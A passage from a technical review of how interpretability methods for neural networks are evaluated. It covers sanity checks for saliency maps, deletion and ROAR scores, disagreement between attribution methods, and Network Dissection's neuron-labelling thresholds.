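The proof is fairly intuitive. Take one patch y of the image and a large number of random filters w. A filter is active only if w · y is positive, so the active filters all point somewhat toward y. In other directions they cancel out, and their average is a multiple of y itself:

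E[w · 1(w · y > 0)] = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

where c is the standard deviation of the weights. An ordinary gradient multiplies each filter by an output weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the sum is noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights, so every active filter pushes in the direction of the patch. Doing this for every patch gives back the picture.

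The method reproduces the image because the network's filters are small. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colors, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to keep the error below 0.1. In a network without local filters, 70,000 hidden units reproduced a small image less accurately than 64 filters did in a convolutional network.

Unlike a random network's filters, a trained network's filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues argue that this removes background from the map without making it depend on the class. They tested the claim with VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, by drawing maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 images. The plain gradient maps differed much more between the two classes than the guided maps did. They also altered a photo of a panda imperceptibly, so that the network classified it as a "busby",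 a type of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but hardly changed the guided map.

Many methods besides guided backpropagation send a modified signal backward through the network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested eight such methods, using iNNvestigate's code for most of them, and found that all but DeepLIFT depended little on the later layers.

They could prove why this happens for one group of these methods, those that pass back only positive contributions. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices sends every starting signal in almost the same direction. Say the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the signal starts as (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". After four layers the signals are (41, 40) and (40, 41), which look identical once scaled for display. On a photo containing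 a cat and a dog, one of these methods produced almost identical maps for the two classes. Other researchers had used the same method to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

The proof does not cover guided backpropagation, for which Sixt and colleagues rely on work by Nie and colleagues. It does suggest letting negative contributions interact with positive ones as a remedy. DeepLIFT does this, and when Sixt and colleagues removed the interaction, DeepLIFT also stopped depending on the later layers.

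### Objections to the test

An earlier workshop paper by the Google Brain group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), also criticized integrated gradients. *A Note about*, a reply by Sundararajan and Taly (2018), showed that the result came mostly from how the group had compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the weights are. Once the researchers take absolute values, these pixels tie for last place in both maps. Two random positive vectors that share zeros in only half their positions have a rank correlation above 0.8.

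Without the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Multiplying the same digits by two sets of random numbers gives roughly the same correlation (0.42). When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. Sundararajan and Taly had invented integrated gradients with a colleague, but anyone can check the point about shared zeros in a few lines of code. They stress that they have shown only that this test did not prove the method untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. The full paper reported rank correlations with and without signs.

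In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of tasks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may too. The two maps can then agree even if the method depends on the weights.

Researchers built tasks where the correct map should differ between a trained network and one with random weights. In one task, each image pairs an object from a first group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from a second group, such as a baboon, and only the first object determines the label. For a network with random weights, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both objects. For a trained network, both methods highlighted only the espresso, so guided backpropagation passes this test.

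The evidence consists mainly of example maps, but it rules out the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on training. It seems compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, in which trained filters determine which patches get through. If a task forces the network to filter out baboons early, the map will show that. On ordinary ImageNet classifiers, however, guided backpropagation still gives nearly the same map for every class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that their test may be too weak to distinguish between methods, since both methods they tested passed.

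Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two further objections. The first is that noise gets an excellent score. SSIM includes a term that measures how two patches vary together, which is near zero for two unrelated noisy maps. A program that returned fresh random numbers each time, without using the network at all, would pass perfectly. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they do so well.

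The second is that randomizing the upper half leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, and a faithful map will leave it blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total. By the formula in the paper, the weak group's total then matches it only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomizing a single layer left the class scores highly correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

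Several of these authors helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods Sixt and colleagues criticized. They point out that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the plain gradient on deletion-type scores, which have problems of their own. They still accept that a map should change when the network does, but recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank the methods that pass.

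### The test after 2021

The randomization test has itself become a standard metric with library support. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, includes it in its catalog. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), whose own method passed the test, reports that the Quantus library offers it in three modes, which randomize layers from the top down, from the bottom up, or one at a time.

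Hedström and colleagues revised the test in 2024 to address some of the objections. One version averages each map over slightly noisy copies of the input, so that random speckle no longer counts as evidence that the map depends on the weights. The other drops the similarity measure and checks whether the map becomes more complex when the whole network is randomized. They reasoned that a trained network's map should have more structure than a random network's. Noise from a program that ignores the network would be equally complex before and after randomization, so it would no longer pass.

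Researchers who build on Captum have also rerun the original sanity checks. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from every method they tried that leaves the gradient unmodified. They caution that the result depends on how the random weights are drawn, and that random networks may simply have noisier gradients.

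Results in recent papers still depend heavily on the choice of measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) presents an image classifier that produces its own attribution map. Two measures of how much the map changed after full randomization gave conflicting results. Its cosine similarity with the original was 0.963, which alone would look like a clear failure, but the top 10% of pixels overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For instance, the maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) rank two pixels in opposite order but have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

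*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from SplitLRP, a new variant of LRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized. Binder and colleagues' argument accounts for some similarity, since all the convolutional layers were intact, but it does not explain why randomizing the layers that choose between classes made no visible difference. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports the opposite result for another new method, whose masks looked like edge drawings. The regions selected before and after full randomization overlapped by only 4% on average across 100 ImageNet images, so the resemblance to an edge detector was misleading.

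### Planted shortcuts

A map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong inputs. To test whether maps highlight the right ones, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to some film reviews and online comments, made these tokens determine the label, and trained text classifiers on the resulting data. In the simplest version, one token determined the label. In the second, that token affected the label only if another special token was present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

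The researchers then verified that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained one, these models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. The planted tokens must therefore be the most important, and a good method should rank them first.

The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is a BiLSTM, like the models in the early attention tests.

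| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87 to 1.00 | 0.37 to 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.38 to 0.45 | 0.20 to 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.35 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.67 to 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 1.00 |

On BERT, the simplest method, taking the length of the gradient, performed best by a wide margin, although some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead, which lets positive and negative entries cancel, gave very poor results. Integrated gradients with the zero baseline, the default in both libraries, did no better than gradient times input. A baseline made of BERT's "mask" token improved results in most cases, while one made of padding tokens often worsened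 them.

These settings have affected published conclusions. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used the mean version of two gradient methods to look for planted tokens in BERT, and found them only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to the settings. A reader of the earlier result could easily have concluded that gradient methods don't work on BERT.

The ranking does not hold for the LSTM, where the gradient's length found about half of the planted tokens in most of the two-token cases. Single-token results were also a poor guide to two-token results. On the LSTM, gradient times input scored perfectly on single tokens in all three datasets but fell to 0.35 in one of the two-token tests. The results come from one training run per model and cover only shortcuts made of particular words. Within those limits, they are good evidence for using the gradient's length to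 look for such shortcuts in BERT.

### What no complete and linear attribution can guarantee

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large family of methods, users cannot in general infer from a positive score that increasing the feature would increase the output, or from a score of zero that the feature has no effect. Many users make these inferences. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

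The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. A method is linear if each feature gets the score it would get on its own whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Both properties sound desirable, and developers have often cited them as advantages.

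The problem is visible with a single feature. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(x) − f(baseline). Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and compare these models:

- f(x) = x/2 rises steadily and reaches 1 at x = 2.
- g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) climbs to 2 at x = 1 and falls back to 1 at x = 2.

Both f and g get a score of 1. But at x = 2, increasing x raises f and lowers g, so nobody can tell from the score which way to move x.

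The theorem generalizes this under two conditions. The baseline must include values outside the neighborhood of x that the user cares about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior near x with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Then, for any two behaviors near x, there are models that show one or the other and get the same score. Any rule for telling them apart from the score satisfies

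sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case probabilities of recognizing each behavior correctly. Flipping a coin achieves exactly 1.

This describes the worst case, and training might not produce such models. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight real datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing. The plain gradient and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

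The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. It provably detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature, because that is what a gradient measures. Integrated gradients can fail to detect this because its scores also depend on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline. Its scores are still a correct way to divide the difference between the output and the baseline output among the features.

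*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a separate impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features and very simple functions, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. For users with a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature, rerunning the model, and repeating this enough times to see the pattern.

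## Can deletion tests tell good attribution maps from bad ones?

The most common scores for grading attribution maps also rely on changing part of an input and rerunning the model. A deletion test removes the parts of the input that a map ranks highest and measures how much the model's output falls. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. But which map scores best often depends on what the tester puts in place of the removed parts.

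### How the scores work

Bach and colleagues outlined an early version in 2015 for images with only black and white pixels. They flipped pixels to the opposite color in order of importance, hence the name pixel flipping. A pixel in a color photo has no opposite, so when Samek and colleagues extended the test to color, testers had to choose a replacement, or fill value. The procedure for one image is:

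1. Rank the pixels by their scores in the attribution map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixel, or a small block, with the fill value, and record the model's probability for the class it originally predicted.
3. Continue down the ranking for L steps.
4. Average the drops in probability.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula as

AOPC = 1/(L+1) · ⟨ Σ_(k=1..L) [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩

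Here f is the probability, x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and higher is better. The deletion score measures the area under the same curve, so lower is better. The insertion score starts with an image made entirely of fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map should make the probability rise quickly.

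For text, the ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, has two similar scores:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(highlighted words only)

Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% probability of being negative. Removing "dull" and "lifeless" lowers this to 30%, and keeping only those two words lowers it to 85%. The first drop is the comprehensiveness, 0.60, and the second is the sufficiency, 0.05. Both are good scores, because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. A faithful explanation can still score badly if the text is redundant. If either word is enough for the model, removing only "dull" leaves the probability unchanged.

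### The choice of fill value

The function f = x₁ + 3(1 − x₂) equals 4 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The table shows how much f falls when we replace one input, and the AOPC of two maps that rank the inputs in opposite orders.

| Fill value | Drop from replacing x₁ | Drop from replacing x₂ | AOPC, x₁ ranked first | AOPC, x₂ ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

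The deletion test favors the map that ranks x₁ first when the fill is 0, and the other map when the fill is 0.5. Replacing x₂ with 0 has no effect because x₂ is already 0, just as painting over a black cat in black leaves the image unchanged.

The choice of fill value also decides which attribution method scores best. On this function, integrated gradients gives scores of (1, 0) with a baseline of 0 and (0.5, 1.5) with a baseline of 0.5, which equal the drops in the table. For any linear model, integrated gradients gets the best possible deletion score if its baseline equals the tester's fill value, so the test partly measures whether the tester and the person who ran integrated gradients chose the same value.

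*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for linear models. If the tester sets deleted pixels to zero, the methods that score best are gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that mask parts of the image. If the tester adds random noise to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best, because the effect depends on each pixel's weight but not on its value.

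They also graded more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, using 11 kinds of fill, including noise, single colors, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed a lot with the fill, and it was similarly unstable on a vision transformer. Someone who wanted a particular method to win could probably find a fill that favored it.

### Images unlike the training data

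The output can also drop because a photo with most of its pixels painted over is unlike the training images. The network may fail on such a photo even if enough information remains for a correct answer.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with the average color, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Evidently, most of the information was still in the photos, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

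This problem affects insertion scores more than deletion scores, because insertion starts from an image of pure fill. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much more stable across fills than deletion rankings, but that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the network's activations. They conclude that insertion mostly rewards maps that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. If so, the insertion ranking is fairly reliable but not a valid measure of faithfulness.

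Realistic fill doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but a generative model filling the deleted area will probably paint more snow, so the prediction won't change. Picard and colleagues found that the existing fills that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data. They propose a fill image optimized so that the network's final layer receives only zeros. It did better on both counts, but testers have to make a new one for every network.

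### ROAR: retraining after removal

To avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images, Hooker and colleagues developed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution map for every training and test image, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average color, and train a new network on the altered training images. Because the new network was trained with the fill, the fill itself should no longer mislead it. If its accuracy on the altered test images is still low, the removed pixels probably contained information that the remaining ones lack.

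They first tried this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which put the informative inputs last, looked good because deleting inputs in that order made accuracy fall fairly quickly. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began deleting the informative inputs.

The main experiment covered 18 attribution methods and variants on three image datasets. It required training five networks on each of 540 modified datasets, or about 2,700 in total. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work when the networks were not retrained. After retraining, removing the pixels these methods ranked highest reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did, and the methods were no better than an edge detector.

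SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, also did worse than random. Two variants did far better than random on all three collections: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. The original SmoothGrad paper did not include SmoothGrad-Squared, but the published code used it by default, so anyone who ran the code without changing the settings got a method that did much better on ROAR than the one in the paper.

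### What ROAR leaves open

ROAR tests an attribution map of one network by removing the inputs the map ranks highest and training a new network on the remaining data. Suppose two inputs carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. A faithful map ranks the first input highest, but once that input is removed, the new network learns to use the second, and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant inputs are a problem. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that ROAR mostly indicates whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

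The new network can also learn from the shape of the holes left by deleted pixels. If the test deletes exactly the pixels of a bird, the hole is bird-shaped. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of missing pixels are an extra cue. This may be part of why the gradient methods did worse than random, since a random pattern of holes contains no information about the class.

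The shape of the holes also affects the score in another way. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each photo in a collection of 200 bird species, without using a network to choose which pixels to remove. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighboring pixels are similar, so a network can mostly reconstruct what a scattered pattern hides, but a solid block may hide the whole bird.

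They then blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. It also improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD, a variant of ROAR, in 2022 to reduce how much information leaks through the holes. Many of the gains were small, but the smoothness of a method's maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

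The earlier *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that smoothing a new method's maps raised their ROAR scores to match those of the leading methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed pixels all over the image. Some of those two methods' advantage on ROAR may therefore come from the shape of their maps rather than their faithfulness.

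Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score better on ROAR after losing all its information about the network. In their example, the label is the first of two coin flips, and the map highlights either the first coin or the second, depending on the network. A map that always highlights the first coin is the same for every network, but it scores better because ROAR then removes the label's only source every time. They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside ROAR, and don't advise abandoning it.

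### Do the scores agree with each other?

Tomsett and colleagues tested several scores with methods that psychologists use to check exams. They used each score to rank the attribution methods on each image, then measured how well the rankings agreed across images. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, using one network with 86% accuracy.

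Their measure of agreement, Krippendorff's α, is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree only by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value for any version of any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. An average over thousands of images can therefore look precise but barely predict which method will give the best map for the next image.

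The order of deletion also mattered. When they deleted the most important pixels first, gradient times input scored best with an average-color fill, and SHAP scored best with random colors. When they deleted the least important pixels first, which should barely change the output if the map is good, the ranking nearly reversed. The edge detector and a method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last.

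An edge detector can win this way because it gives low scores to large areas of one color, and painting over them removes little. The methods that came last also give some pixels negative scores, and deleting those first did more damage than deleting random pixels. This did not happen on the 1,600 images where the network was least confident.

For SHAP, the scores from the two deletion orders had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other, maps that did well in one order tended to do badly in the other. The network probably loses confidence more easily on some images, whichever pixels are deleted first. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one network can't be generalized to all uses of these scores, but Picard and colleagues have since found the same sensitivity to fill in much larger networks.

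### The disagreement problem

People want a score for attribution maps partly because attribution methods often contradict each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They cared mostly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

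Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods on four datasets. When ranking the top 11 words for a news-text classifier, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

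The agreement measures also need careful interpretation. One is the share of top features that two methods have in common. For a seven-feature dataset on criminal defendants, the study compared each method's top five. Any two sets of five out of seven have at least three in common, so this measure could not fall below 0.6 however much the methods disagreed.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve disagreements. They report that 86% relied on personal rules of thumb or had no way to decide, but this figure comes from only 14 people. Seven had a rule of thumb, such as preferring the newest or best-documented method, five had no answer, and two suggested metrics such as fidelity.

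The disagreement persists in recent work. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) applied five methods to three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373. Integrated gradients scored best on the deletion test for most proteins, but every method scored badly for two of the five because the predicted probability stayed near 1 throughout the deletions. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that no method found what the models relied on. It could also mean that these models predict binding even when most of the DNA is masked, in which case no ranking could have scored well.

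*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This might reduce users' confusion without making the explanations more faithful.

### Quantus and MetaQuantus

In 2022, Hedström and colleagues released Quantus, a free software library that lets users compute many of these scores with a few lines of code. *Unifying VXAI* lists 27 metrics for it. According to Kibria and colleagues, the metrics fall into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic.

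Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that results can depend significantly on the fill, on how users normalize the maps, and on whether they keep the signs of the scores. For example, scores of −3 and 1 change order if a user takes absolute values. The guidelines also say that the metrics' inventors have not verified the library's versions. These versions are likely to differ from the originals, because the original code is mostly unavailable and some papers omit the exact formula or settings. The guidelines advise users to include a random explanation as a control and never to rely on a single metric.

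Several of the same researchers then built MetaQuantus to test the metrics themselves (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023, *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*). Because the true explanations are unknown, they test each metric's reliability, not its validity. They first change the image or the network's weights slightly, without changing the prediction, and check whether the metric's scores and rankings stay similar. Then they make a change large enough to alter the prediction and check whether the scores get worse. The final result is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1.

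On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.698. Faithfulness Correlation, which deletes random groups of pixels and correlates the drops in output with the groups' total importance, scored 0.480. A metric that returned the same number for every map would score about 0.5, because it would get full marks for stability and none for reacting to large changes. After a slight change, Faithfulness Correlation ranked an attribution method in the same position about a third of the time, which is what chance would give with three methods. Pixel flipping did so about 71% of the time.

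This is good evidence against using Faithfulness Correlation to rank methods in that setting, but only modest evidence for pixel flipping. The test keeps the fill value fixed, so it can't show whether a different value would change the ranking.

Packaging these metrics in Quantus made unvalidated scores easy to report. With 27 metrics and several settings for each, someone promoting a new attribution method can also look for a combination that favors it. But before the library existed, Tomsett and colleagues had already found in 2019 that researchers calculated the same metrics in different ways, often without explaining their choice of fill. Quantus gave researchers shared code with visible settings, and MetaQuantus used that code to compare ten metrics under the same conditions. The library probably did more to expose the disagreement than to cause it.

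Many researchers don't use any such score. Zhou and colleagues had a language model extract the methods from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025, and checked 100 of the results by hand. They found that 86% of the papers used a single interpretability method, and nearly half validated its explanations by visual inspection.

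## Do activation thresholds reveal what a neuron represents?

An attribution map scores the parts of a single input. To find out what a neuron responds to in general, researchers look at thousands of inputs and search for a concept that matches the neuron's activations. They usually pick a threshold first and treat the neuron as "on" above it and "off" below.

Applying a threshold to a neuron's activations makes them easy to compare with concept labels, which are mostly yes-or-no. A pixel either belongs to a lamp or doesn't, while a neuron's activation there might be 0.3 or 7. The threshold turns each activation into a one or a zero, so a researcher can count how often it agrees with the label. The network itself doesn't apply this threshold, so activations of 0.3 and 7 have different effects on the next layer.

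Zero is a natural threshold for a ReLU neuron, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses it for SAE features, but researchers need a reason to choose any higher threshold.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the best-known threshold. They wanted to label the units of image classifiers automatically, where a unit is one convolutional filter with an activation at every position of a grid. They put together a dataset called Broden, which has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colors, textures, objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. The method has four steps:

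1. Run every image through the network and collect the unit's activations at all positions.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of these positions, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image, and mark the pixels where the activation is above T.
4. For each concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU) across all images:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labeled) / (pixels marked, labeled or both)

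If the best concept's IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. The number of different concepts with a detector is the layer's interpretability score.

An IoU of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labeled areas are the same size, only about 8% of the marked pixels show the concept. The best bus and airplane units had an IoU above 0.25, which means more than 40% under the same assumption.

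The paper gives no reason for the 0.5% activation threshold. Its only defense of the 0.04 IoU cutoff is that other values change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. That is a reasonable defense for ranking networks, but it doesn't justify calling any particular unit a grass detector. A results page from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind the method, lists 102 of a layer's 256 units as detectors, including a grass unit and a water unit with a rounded IoU of 0.04.

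Together, the two numbers also limit which concepts the method can find. The marked pixels make up 0.5% of the total. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, even a unit that marks nothing else can't get above 0.04, because 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04. Every pixel in Broden has one of eleven color names, so the average color covers about 9% of the pixels, and a perfect detector for it would have an IoU of at most 0.055. A perfect detector for a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels could reach 1. (For other kinds of concept the limits vary somewhat, because the method skips images that have no label of the same kind.)

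Bau and colleagues tested their labels in two ways. In one, they showed people 15 images containing the patches that activated a unit most strongly, and asked whether the label described most of those patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, these figures were 37% and 82%.

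The second test is more convincing. The researchers replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The score therefore measures a property of individual units that random mixtures mostly lack. The researchers did not compare 0.5% with other thresholds in either test.

### Later papers and code

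Later work kept the numbers, mostly without further argument. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reused both numbers with the same one-sentence justification. The code for *Net2Vec*, a method for finding concepts in combinations of filters, began as a copy of Network Dissection's code.

In 2020, Mu and Andreas extended the method from single concepts to logical formulas, such as "water OR river". *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) describes the top 0.5% as the convention in this line of work, calls the fixed threshold "ad-hoc", and notes that longer formulas can artificially raise the IoU. For language models, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) gives zero as a possible threshold and observes that Mu and Andreas did not check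 whether the explanations were faithful.

The script *dissect_all.sh*, from later Network Dissection code, marks the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5% but still requires an IoU of 0.04. A perfect detector for an average color can now reach an IoU of 0.11 instead of 0.055, so the same threshold is much easier to meet.

Recent papers still use IoU. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) treats it as an established metric and breaks it down into simpler quantities. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports it separately for different activation ranges, along with two other scores.

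### Reading only the strongest examples

Many researchers skip the overlap score and look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that a network trained only to recognize scenes had developed detectors for objects. According to Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Zhou's team had people label the 60 images that activated each unit most, and counted the unit as an object detector if more than 75% of those images had the same label.

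Gale and colleagues applied a similar rule to AlexNet, using 721,536 photos that the network classified correctly. By this rule, one unit is an excellent butterfly detector, because 59 of the 60 photos that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But 1,182 of the collection's 1,241 monarch photos fell below the cutoff, and the unit's activation was zero on 72 of them. Lowering the cutoff doesn't help much, because at the threshold with the best balance of hits and false alarms, more than 99% of the photos above it showed something other than monarchs.

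If we count whole photos instead of pixels, this unit's IoU with the cutoff at 60 photos is 59 / (60 + 1,241 − 59), or about 0.048. The low IoU makes the poor match obvious, but the unit would still pass a minimum IoU of 0.04.

Gale and colleagues also looked at the units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. None of these units met the 75% rule. Each ImageNet photo has only one label, so some photos counted as errors may contain an unlabeled bus. Gale and colleagues accept that these units respond to features that are more common in one class than in others, and that how selective a "detector" must be is partly a matter of terminology.

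### The BERT illusion

The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can also suggest different meanings depending on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two Wikipedia datasets and a collection of online novels through BERT. They picked neurons in the final layer at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences with the highest activation at the marker that BERT puts before a sentence.

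On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent the meaning of songs, and the sentences that activated it most included ones about Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had used only one dataset could have confidently mislabeled the neuron.

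To measure how common this is, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Strongest for a random mixture of neurons | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns in the top sentences are real, since random sentences rarely had any. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, and random mixtures of neurons had patterns just as often as single neurons did. Zhou, Bau and colleagues had seen something similar in image networks. The top images for some random mixtures looked like those of a consistent head detector, although the IoU over the whole dataset was lower.

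Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each dataset. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten most extreme sentences tend to resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

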